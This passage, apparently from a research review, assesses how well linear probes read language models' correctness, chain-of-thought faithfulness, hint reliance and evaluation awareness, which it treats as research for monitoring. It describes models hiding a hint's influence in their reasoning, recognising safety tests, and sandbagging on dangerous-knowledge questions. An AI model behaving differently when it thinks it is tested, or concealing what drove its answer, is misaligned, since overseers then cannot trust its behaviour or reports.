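| KnowLogic | 62–72% | 21–58% | 0.03–0.10 |

Most of the intermediate answers on GSM8K and MATH are right, so a probe can reach high accuracy there without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The probe for a sixth model, QwQ-32B, labels nearly every GSM8K answer as correct and is 83% accurate.

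On AIME, the probe for the 8B Llama model has an accuracy of 85%, but only 37% of the answers it calls correct are right, and it finds only 38% of the right ones. If a share p of the test answers are right, the probe misses 0.62p of them and wrongly accepts about 0.65p. Its errors add up to 15%, so

0.62p + 0.65p = 0.15

which gives a p of about 0.12. Calling every answer wrong would therefore be about 88% accurate. The probe still ranks answers well on this data, with an AUROC of 0.80. Its AUROC is 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on KnowLogic.

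The calibration error in the table is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups the answers by the probability the probe assigns them and compares the average probability in each group with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (n_g/n) · |average probability − share right|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and n the total. A probe can have a low error without separating right answers from wrong ones. If 75% of answers are right, a probe that assigns every answer a probability of 0.75 has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' probes do both reasonably well on familiar data. On new data, ranking tends to hold up better than calibration. For the 8B Llama model, a probe trained on MATH has an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME, only 0.04 below the one trained there, but its calibration error rises from 0.10 to 0.28.

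Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the 8B Llama model's reasoning on MATH problems as soon as it gave an intermediate answer a probability of being correct above a threshold. The probe selected for this model and dataset was linear.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | – |
| Stop above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

Stopping after a fixed number of answers was correct about 82.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% when using the probe with a threshold of 0.80 and roughly the same number of tokens.

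The paper concludes that the models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use this information efficiently. The savings show that much of the later reasoning was unnecessary. But a rule based only on the text, such as stopping when two answers in a row agree, might save as much. The probe could be detecting the same agreement, since the activation at the end of a section can reflect everything the model has written so far.

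Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long chains of reasoning. This probe did much worse than the one on the reasoning model, even when both were used to classify final answers as correct or incorrect. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. The longer text may also contain more clues, such as a failed check.

### After the answer, and errors planted by researchers

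Once a model has answered a question, another model that knows more about the subject may judge the answer better than the one that wrote it. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) found this in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They fine-tuned two language models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to judge whether answers to MMLU, a large set of exam questions, were correct. They trained the models themselves, not linear probes. Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%.

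A much smaller judge can also do well if it is trained on enough past results. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, and it judged whether Llama3.1-8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.890. Training on Llama3.1-8B's answers alone gave 0.857. Neither judge had access to Llama's activations.

Researchers sometimes study error detection by planting mistakes. They might change "7 × 8 = 56" to "7 × 8 = 54" in a correct solution and train a probe to detect the change. This is different from training a probe to predict the model's own errors, because a planted mistake is a property of the text itself, like the falsehood of "Paris is in Australia".

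The two kinds of error can also affect the activations differently. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to "56" after "7 × 8 =". A planted "54" then has a probability of at most 10%, and a probe can detect the mistake because the text is unexpected. If the model writes "54" itself while always choosing its most probable token, then "54" was the most probable token, so the probe can't rely on the mistake being unexpected.

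A probe trained on planted errors could therefore be nearly perfect on them and miss most of the model's own mistakes. Some evidence suggests that these mistakes can be hard to detect from activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chi and colleagues, who found that when a model recalls incorrect knowledge, its activations look just like those for a correct answer. The intermediate answers in Zhang and colleagues' study are all the model's own, so the study's scores are more relevant here than scores on planted errors.

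### Own activations against another model's

A probe that predicts a model's errors may be detecting how hard the question is, or it may be detecting self-knowledge, meaning information about the model's chances of answering correctly that isn't available from outside. Researchers can test this by training two probes to predict whether model A answered correctly, one from A's activations on the question and the other from model B's. If A's activations contain self-knowledge, the probe that uses them should do better.

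Xiao and colleagues ran a version of this test with their fine-tuned models, this time without showing them the answers. Llama3-70B predicted its own success on MMLU with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama gets about 78% of these questions right, so always predicting success would do as well as either model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which model has better information, though Xiao and colleagues take it as evidence that models have little self-knowledge.

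Ashuach and colleagues ran the test with linear probes, scored by AUROC, on three factual datasets and two mathematical ones. They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and an embedding model of similar size, and later added Qwen-3-32B. On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage in predicting whether it would answer correctly. Gemma's activations were slightly better than the others at predicting Gemma's correctness, but they were also unusually good at predicting the other models' correctness, so Gemma probably just represents questions better.

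However, a tie on the full test set could hide self-knowledge. The two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. If B's activations perfectly revealed whether B would answer correctly, and nothing else, a probe on them would still predict A's success with about 80% accuracy. It would be wrong on all of the other 20%.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on the ones where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the model's own activations minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's activations, averaged over layers.

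| Model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On disagreements in two of the three factual datasets, a model's own activations were better in every case, and the differences were statistically significant. Results on the third, Mintaka, were less consistent. The advantage disappeared in mathematics. On GSM1K, a set of school math problems, other models' activations were often better, though each pair of the three smaller models had only 142 to 216 disagreements.

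The advantage on factual questions is real but very small. Ashuach and colleagues describe it as about 5%, which is a share of the distance between the other model's score and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, so the distance is

0.034/0.068 = 0.50

The other model's activations therefore score about 0.50, which is chance, and Gemma's own activations score about 0.53. For the other factual disagreements in the table, the same calculation gives roughly 0.49 to 0.57 for the models' own activations. On all TriviaQA questions, Gemma's own activations score about 0.75.

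Scores on these questions should be low, because the selection removes those that are easy or hard for both models. Averaging over layers also hides some of the advantage, which is near zero in early layers, grows with depth, and reaches 0.081 at the best layer for Gemma on TriviaQA. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from the retrieval of particular facts, which differs from model to model. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on its structure, which any capable model can represent.

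In another experiment, they tested how much of the signal comes from the subject of the question. They kept only the names and nouns, put them into a sentence of the form "This text discusses …", and trained probes on the model's activations for that sentence. These probes retained 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance in AUROC on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA, 54% on Mintaka and 76% on MATH, where words such as "eigenvalue" hint at the difficulty. On GSM1K they fell to chance, since a mention of a savings account is little guide to how hard the sum is.

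These results also suggest another explanation for Lugoloobi and colleagues' lead of 0.08 over word counts on MATH. Word counts are a weak text baseline, and a language model's activations represent much more about what a problem requires. If another model's activations predict success on MATH as well as the model's own do, the lead probably comes from a better representation of the problem rather than from self-knowledge.

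## How the model reached its answer, and whether it registers a test

Researchers can label correctness by marking a model's answers, but they can't see two other meta-cognitive properties in its output: whether its written reasoning reflects what produced its answer, and whether it takes a prompt for a test. Linear probes for the first property mostly score an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.85 on familiar data. Probes for the second reach about 0.65 to 0.85 when the label is where the prompt came from, but only 0.45 to 0.66 when the label is whether a specially trained model took the prompt for a test.

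### Labels from hints

Researchers call a model's chain of thought (the steps it writes before its answer) faithful if those steps produced the answer. To test this, they can ask the same question with and without a hint. Suppose a model picks C without the hint, but picks D when the prompt ends with "I think the answer is D". If its steps derive D without mentioning the hint, they leave out something that changed the answer. The label comes from comparing the two runs, so nobody has to judge from the text whether the reasoning is sincere.

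Random sampling can also change the answer. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time will fail once and then succeed in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of cases, even if the hint has no effect.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B mathematics problems without a hint and kept the correct solutions as genuine reasoning. They then added a hint, a user's correct guess at the answer, to the problems each model had got wrong. For the second class, they kept the solutions that gave that answer without mentioning the hint. Both classes contain only correct answers, so a probe can't succeed by detecting wrong ones. But the hinted problems are all ones the model had failed without a hint, so a probe can do fairly well by detecting difficulty.

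The labels are also noisy. Llama solved 59% of the hinted problems when it retried them without a hint, so it may have found many of the answers by itself. When Angdembay and colleagues kept only the 47 of 185 problems that Llama failed on two further attempts, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.818. They see this as consistent with cleaner labels, but the remaining problems may also be the hardest, which would make difficulty a better cue.

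### Training on instructed reasoning, testing on hints

In a simpler dataset from the same study, the model either solved a problem normally or was given the correct answer and asked for convincing steps that lead to it. The label records which instruction the model got, as in Zou and colleagues' honesty contrast. The researchers removed the instruction or the hint before recording the activations, so the probes could not detect its wording directly.

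| AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed reasoning, probe | 0.739 | 0.809 |
| Instructed reasoning, surface features of style | 0.639 | 0.545 |
| Hinted answers, probe | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Hinted answers, surface features of style | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| Hinted answers, text classifier | 0.611 | 0.751 |
| Hinted answers, probe on the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |

On the hinted answers, the probes beat the best baseline by 0.106 for Llama and 0.084 for Qwen. With that baseline as the floor in Garg's correction, the scores are

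(0.752 − 0.646)/(1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.30

for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. The activations contain something that these baselines miss, but much of the raw score comes from the question and the style of the answer.

Instructed reasoning was detectable in all seven models studied, with held-out AUROCs from 0.558 to 0.809. Scores were highest in ordinary instruction-following models and lowest in models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

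In Llama, probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other average 0.61 to 0.63 across layers and reach 0.65 at the best layer. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset score higher, at 0.74 and 0.75. So the two kinds of after-the-fact reasoning have something in common, but the overlap is only partial. What they share could be a feature of mathematical solutions that a model writes when the answer is already in its context, rather than unfaithfulness.

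### Comparison with human judgements

Angdembay and colleagues checked both datasets against FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of model answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. About 69% of the unfaithful answers are wrong. Wrongness alone predicts the label with an AUROC of about 0.70, so a probe for faithfulness could score that well by detecting wrong answers. To prevent this, the researchers analysed wrong and right answers separately.

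Among wrong answers, a probe trained on the human labels scored 0.67 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen, each with a margin of about 0.08. Among right answers, it scored 0.70 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama, but with only 26 unfaithful examples, the Llama result was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the choice of layer.

GPT-4o-mini did about as well as the probe, or better, by reading the text. Across the four models in the benchmark, it scored 0.68 on wrong answers and 0.83 on right ones. On Llama's wrong answers, its ratings barely correlated with the probe's, and combining the two helped modestly. This is some evidence that activations add information, though it comes from 144 examples.

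Label noise limits all of these scores. The benchmark had 185 unfaithful explanations of correct answers when it was introduced, and the version that Angdembay and colleagues used has 107. If its maintainers revise the labels this much, even a perfect probe would score well below 1.0 on one version or the other.

The instructed dataset was a poor substitute for the human labels. In Llama, probes trained on it averaged 0.431 on wrong answers, slightly worse than chance, and 0.557 on right ones. Probes trained on hinted answers averaged 0.616 on wrong answers and reached 0.694 at the best layer. A probe trained on the question alone with the same hint labels did not transfer, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the hinted-answer probes' scores.

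The positive result for hints, however, varied with the model and the dataset. In Qwen, the same transfer averaged 0.484. When the hinted problems came from LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the pattern reversed, with Qwen's probes averaging 0.553 and Llama's no longer transferring. I therefore put more weight on the negative result for instructed reasoning than on the positive one for hints.

A popular test of faithfulness that uses no probes also did badly. It deletes steps from the chain of thought and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, assuming that a faithful answer depends on its steps. Its AUROC against the human labels was 0.349, so it ranked unfaithful explanations above faithful ones more often than not. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved the problem can fill in a missing step, while one justifying an answer it was given may become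 less likely to give that answer without the step. Dependence on the written steps therefore differs from what people call faithful reasoning, and probes for the two should not be expected to agree.

### Probes for reliance on a hint

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, trained probes to detect whether a model's answer relied on a misleading hint. They used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. If p(D) is the probability of the hinted option D, an example counts as influenced when

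p(D with the hint) − p(D without it) > 0.1

This label is less sensitive to chance than a comparison of two sampled answers. It also covers cases where the hint raised the probability of D from, say, 0.05 to 0.20 but the model still chose C.

Across this task and two others, the probes had held-out accuracies of 0.83 to 0.91, among the highest for a property of a model's own reasoning. But the hint task may be easier than it sounds. According to the main text, the probe uses the last token of the hint, but according to the appendix, it uses the letter of the model's answer. The appendix is probably right about the reported scores, since its table of settings and its later experiments also use the answer letter. By that point the model has chosen its answer, so the probe may only have to detect whether the answer matches the hint.

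A rule that does just this needs no activations. Since the hints are wrong, the rule makes a mistake mainly when the model would have picked the hinted option anyway. Without hints, the three models answered 70% to 81% of the questions correctly. If their errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would have picked the hinted one about

(1 − 0.70)/3 = 10% to (1 − 0.81)/3 ≈ 6%

of the time. The rule would then identify switches to the hinted answer with about 90% to 94% accuracy. Switches are not quite the same as shifts in probability, but the two nearly coincide here, because the probe agrees with the switch label on 93% to 96% of test questions. For Qwen3-8B, the probe found an influence in only 14% of cases, so always answering "no influence" would also be right about 86% of the time.

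However, the original probe did worse when Qwen3-8B wrote a long reasoning trace before answering. Its macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages the two classes, fell from 0.92 to 0.78. Retraining the probe on examples with long traces raised the score to 0.89.

Llama and Gemma acknowledged the hint in only 23% to 29% of the cases where the probes indicated that it had influenced the answer. Errors by the probes and by the language model that judged the acknowledgements both affect this figure.

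Another task, long multiplication, has a better control. Hong and colleagues changed one of the intermediate results in the model's working. In 37 × 84, for example, the two partial products are 148 and 2,960. If the experimenter changes 148 to 151 and the model writes 3,111, it is adding the partial products as written. If it still writes 3,108, it has probably recalled the answer. The probe learned to predict, from the token just before the sum, which of these the model would do.

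Such a probe might only detect whether the model will get the answer right. To check, the researchers compared wrong answers that followed the written numbers with right answers that did not. On average, the probe scored the first group higher, 0.595 against 0.496 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.585 against 0.340 in Qwen3-8B. So it detects more than correctness, though the gap in Gemma is small. Its labels mark whether an answer depends on the written steps, which, as the deletion test showed, can differ from whether human readers judge the steps faithful.

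### Progress through the reasoning

Some researchers have looked for a simpler fact about a model's reasoning, namely how much of it is left. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided each reasoning trace into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify the part a token came from. For a token at position k in a trace of m tokens, the label depends only on k/m. They trained on traces of up to 16,000 tokens and kept longer ones for a separate test. These are the results at a middle layer, with errors measured in tenths of the trace:

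| Model | Accuracy | Average error | Accuracy, long traces | Average error, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 1.57 | 13.1% | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 1.43 | 25.2% | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 1.09 | 21.2% | 2.02 |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The accuracies look low partly because neighbouring tenths are hard to tell apart, and on traces of familiar length the best probe is off by an average of only about 11% of the trace. The signal weakens on long traces and is nearly gone for DeepScaleR, where the probe's average error is 2.95 tenths, worse than the 2.5 tenths from always guessing the fifth tenth.

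The labels make it hard to tell progress from position. In the training data, token 15,000 can only fall in the last tenth of a trace, because no trace is longer than 16,000 tokens. In a 30,000-token trace, it is the halfway point. A probe that detects only how many tokens have passed would do reasonably well in training but overestimate progress on long traces. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues therefore treat their result as evidence about position in the trace, not as proof that the models track how near they are to a solution.

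The accuracy of any predictor is also limited because the same unfinished trace can end soon or go on for thousands of tokens, depending on which words the model samples next. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues generated several continuations from the same starting point and found that the implied progress varied. It varied least in Qwen3-4B, which may be one reason its probe scored best.

### Whether the text is a test

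Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use, so researchers want to know whether models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability they call evaluation awareness. Most probe studies label each prompt by its source, counting benchmark questions as tests and messages from real users as deployment. The label therefore describes the prompt, as a harmfulness label does.

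In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained difference-of-means probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contains questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" Each question appears twice, once with the lettered option for "Yes" as the answer and once with the option for "No". The researchers varied which letter stood for "Yes", so the letter's effect largely cancels out.

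Nguyen and colleagues tested the probes on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which contains both test prompts and ordinary requests. The best probe from each of six training sets had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.83, and the one trained on yes–no questions scored 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. They chose the best of 80 layers on the same data, which inflates the probes' scores somewhat, but probably not by enough to explain the gap of about 0.2 between the yes–no probe and these baselines. However, the baselines are very simple, and a classifier based on how often each word appears might come much closer.

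They then applied this probe to several datasets of deceptive behaviour. It classified 100% of insider-trading prompts as tests, 94% of sandbagging prompts and 81% of role-play prompts, but only 37% of a set of shorter, more realistic situations. They conclude that models may recognise many safety tests as artificial. The model could equally be representing some feature of format or subject that those prompts share with the test prompts, without concluding that it is being tested.

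The probe's errors are ambiguous in the same way. It classified some real users' requests as tests, including one to find the three least common values in a list. This counts as an error because the prompt came from a real user, but the request looks like a benchmark question. The model may well have registered it as a test, in which case the probe classified the model's internal state correctly.

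### Larger models and other benchmarks

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that awareness rises with size according to a power law, a curve in which multiplying the size by a given factor always multiplies the result by the same amount. Their measure is

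|AUROC − 0.5|

at the best layer. This measure treats a probe that ranks the prompts the wrong way round as evidence of awareness, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7. It also favours large models slightly, because they have more layers to choose from.

The exceptions are a bigger problem. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because their results were anomalous, and an appendix shows that they do not follow the trend. Gemma-3-27B is also an outlier. For one 20-billion-parameter model, the score depended heavily on the chat template. The remaining models may show a real trend, but I don't think they support forecasts for larger models.

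Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested six newer models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts with contrasting framings, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then used it to distinguish prompts in MASK, the honesty benchmark, from messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model.

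MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that surface features are unlikely to explain the result, because the training pairs match in these respects. Matching guards against learning a cue from the training data, but the learned direction can still respond to topic or style in new prompts, and something like this seems to happen here. The AUROC is below chance in several layers, especially in the Olmo models. In one Nemotron model, the last-token score is about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance later, which would be strange if the probe were detecting a considered judgement about being tested. Heidari and colleagues also cite a warning by Devbunova (2026) that prompt format can confound such probes.

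They also compared the probe's scores with what the models wrote. GPT-5.4 rated each response from 0 to 3 for signs that the model thought it was being tested, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses got a 0. The rank correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than the best result from random directions.

This is less damning than it sounds, because the ratings leave little room for correlation. If a share p of the responses gets a non-zero rating, even a probe that ranks all of them above the rest has a rank correlation of only about

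√(3p(1 − p))

which is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, with 6.1% non-zero ratings, and 0.07 for Nemotron, with 0.17%. For Qwen3-32B, the observed 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 for predicting a non-zero rating, but the best random direction gets about 0.67. The experiment therefore gives little evidence either way about whether the probe detects what a model takes the prompt for.

Adding the direction to the activations made some models write more about tests. The average rating rose by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B and by about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Part of this effect may come from the direction promoting words related to evaluation.

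### Whether the model takes it for a test

The source of a prompt does not show whether the model took it for a test. A user may try a jailbreak out of curiosity, and a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. Asking the model afterwards changes the situation, and its spontaneous remarks are unreliable evidence. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unasked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

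Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to get the model itself to label when it believes it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put § in an answer whenever they have that belief. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests in its reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. The researchers could then record activations before the sign appeared and check whether a probe could predict it.

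With a system prompt that identified it as one of the models in the documents, the trained model produced the sign at very different rates:

| Prompts | No further information | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

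HarmBench and MMLU are both benchmarks, but the model marked only 5% of HarmBench prompts as tests, a lower rate than for messages from real users. A probe that perfectly identified the source of these prompts would therefore do badly at predicting which ones the model marked, and vice versa.

The last two columns are good evidence that the sign is connected to the idea of being tested, not just to exam formats, but it is an imperfect label. It correlates with the original model's remarks about exam-like questions but not with its remarks about the intent behind a request. The training examples also paired benchmark prompts with the sign and WildChat messages with its absence, which may have taught the model to react partly to format. On tasks with software tools, the sign stayed rare even when the prompt identified the task as a test.

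Donnelly and colleagues tried ten linear probes built on the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. One of them, the contrastive direction, comes from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. Another comes from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned tests. Here are the AUROCs of these two just before the model started its reasoning.

| Prompts | Contrastive direction | Best probe |
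|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 |

The medians for all four contrastive directions fell between 0.45 and 0.56. Directions built the same way separate one source from another in Heidari and colleagues' data, but here, within a single source, they mostly fail to pick out the prompts that the model treats as tests. The models differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but this result is what we would expect if the earlier scores came largely from differences between the sources.

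The high scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, mean little because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without that dataset, the best probe is clearly above chance only on WildChat.

The median of 0.661 is optimistic because the researchers picked the best of ten probes and eleven positions by their results. But the test was also harsh, because the probes came from the original model and training may have moved the relevant directions. A probe trained on the § sign itself would probably score higher, but it could succeed by detecting the plan to write the sign, which would be useless for monitoring a model that doesn't announce its beliefs. Methods other than linear probes did not solve the problem either. The best, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to say,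 had a median of 0.717.

The contrastive direction predicted the sign poorly, but steering with it worked. Pushing activations towards "evaluation" raised the rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing them towards "deployment" lowered it to 0.2%. Nguyen and colleagues got the opposite result with their own directions. They told Llama to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the loss.

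### States created by instruction

Some reported scores for metacognitive properties are much higher. A 2026 study of six "metacognitive states" reports decoding scores that rise from 0.63 to 1.00 with model size, and a 2025 study of tool use reports near-optimal accuracy. Whether such scores hold for states that arise without prompting depends on the labels. If they do, they are strong counterexamples to the view that a model's own processing is hard to decode.

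When an experimenter creates a state by instruction, for example by telling a model to be unsure of itself, the two classes of text usually differ in tone and wording, and a probe can use these differences. Larger models follow instructions more fully, so their two classes may be easier to separate even if the probe detects only style. A score that rises to 1.00 with model size could therefore reflect either the state or the style. Angdembay and colleagues' probes detected instructed reasoning in every model but did not carry over to the human labels, which is a reason for caution. A fair test would compare the probe with a text baseline, then apply it to examples in which nobody told the model what state to be in.

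Tool use raises a different problem, because the question often determines the label. Any model needs a tool to find today's weather, and none needs one to add 2 and 2. Near-perfect accuracy on such questions is weak evidence that a model represents the limits of its own knowledge. Questions that one model can answer from memory and another can't would be more informative, as they were for predicting correctness.

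## Comparing the scores on equal terms

To compare how clearly a model represents two properties, we need to know each probe's accuracy, the accuracy that word counts alone achieve, and the highest accuracy possible given randomness in the labels. Few probe studies report either of the last two. Suppose a probe for one property is 95% accurate and a probe for another is 70% accurate. If word counts are 94% accurate on the first property, the first probe adds only one point. If word counts are 50% accurate on the second property and randomness in the labels limits any predictor to 75%, the second probe adds 20 of the 25 points available.

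### A floor and a ceiling for each score

Garg defines the limits for any target T, such as the location of a city or the truth of a statement. Let I be the full input that the model receives and O a simple description of it, such as its word counts. The floor is the best score that O allows and the ceiling is the best that I allows. For numerical targets, both are values of R², the share of the variation in T that a prediction accounts for:

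floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)]/Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)]/Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T for someone who knows O, and E averages it over the examples. A probe with a score of R² covers a share

U = (R² − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

of the distance between them. For categories, accuracy replaces R². A model computes its activations from its input, so no probe can truly beat the ceiling, but a probe can score below the floor if the activations have lost some of the information in O.

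This correction can nearly remove a large gap between two scores. In scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, a probe has an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors are 0.60 and 0.13, and the ceiling is 0.97 for both, so the scores cover 57% and 52% of the distance from floor to ceiling.

The ceiling can also change with the data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires inferring how much the studies' true effects differ. On a new kind of data, the R² of a probe for the studies' combined precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of it that the probe reached rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. A lower transfer score can therefore mean that the new data contain less information about the target, even if the model represents it as well as before.

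### What wording alone achieves

Garg then re-examined four published sets of language-model probes. For the text-based ones, he trained classifiers on short runs of letters or words, using the same training examples as the probe. He set the ceiling at 1, because the training examples cannot supply the knowledge needed to estimate it. A ceiling that is too high makes U too low, while a weak text classifier makes it too high, so the values are approximate. These are some of the results:

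| Target | Metric | Floor | Linear probe | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide, Llama-2-70B | R² | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location of places in New York City, Llama-2-70B | R² | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello board, discs as black or white | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, discs as own or opponent's | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to Spanish words | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
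| User's age | Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The Othello model predicts moves in the board game. The baseline for its probes guesses each disc's colour from which player placed it, ignoring that discs change colour during play. A linear probe for black and white discs does worse than this baseline, while one for the player's own and the opponent's discs is nearly perfect. Whether the model appears to represent the board linearly therefore depends on how one labels the discs.

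A classifier that uses only a statement's wording predicts truth at close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but with 97% to 99% accuracy on the number comparisons. For example, sentences of the form "x is larger than y" are almost always false when they contain "than ninety". A probe's high accuracy within the number comparison datasets is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

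The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary is much better evidence. The text classifier scores 0.49 there, while Marks and Tegmark's probes score 0.97 in both the 13B and 70B models. The text classifier had little chance of success because the two datasets share almost no informative words. The comparison therefore rules out memorised wording as the explanation for the probes' scores, but not every other feature that correlates with truth.

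Probes did poorly on two other transfers. When trained on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences, the probe is right 7% of the time in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. A text classifier gets every one of these sentences wrong, because the cues it learned are reversed. Probes trained on affirmative city sentences score 75% (13B) and 37% (70B) on the negated versions, compared with 35% for the text classifier. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated city sentences score 96% and 99% on negated Spanish translations, compared with 50% for the text classifier.

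The user attributes come from role-played conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users with a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. Chen and colleagues reported probe accuracies of 94% to 98%, but Garg's text classifier gets 92% to 98%. When he trains it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tests it on Llama's, its accuracy falls to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. Because the role-players were supposed to reveal the attribute, these accuracies cannot settle whether the model represents its user.

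Role-played lies can have an even higher floor. The system prompts in the original persona data of von Klinski and colleagues reveal every label, so a probe can't score above the floor. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) uses a different control in its study of dialogue from Werewolf, a game in which some players hide their roles. Word-count classifiers separated honest players with special roles from ordinary villagers at least as well as they separated groups that differed in deception, so their success wasn't evidence that they were detecting lies.

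Sycophancy, too, can be detected largely from the wording of the reply. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 for weighted word counts on Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 0.91 to 0.97 on Gemma-3-12B's. Activation probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama, but only 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma. Probes compared more favourably in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), where a word-count classifier did significantly worse on new datasets than a probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

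### The ceiling for predicting correctness

A statement is already true or false when a probe scores it. But if a model samples its words at random, nothing has yet settled whether its next answer will be right. Let pᵢ be the probability that it answers question i correctly. A probe that forecasts success will be right with probability pᵢ, and one that forecasts failure will be right with probability 1 − pᵢ. Its expected accuracy over n questions therefore cannot exceed

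(1/n) Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

even if it knows every pᵢ exactly.

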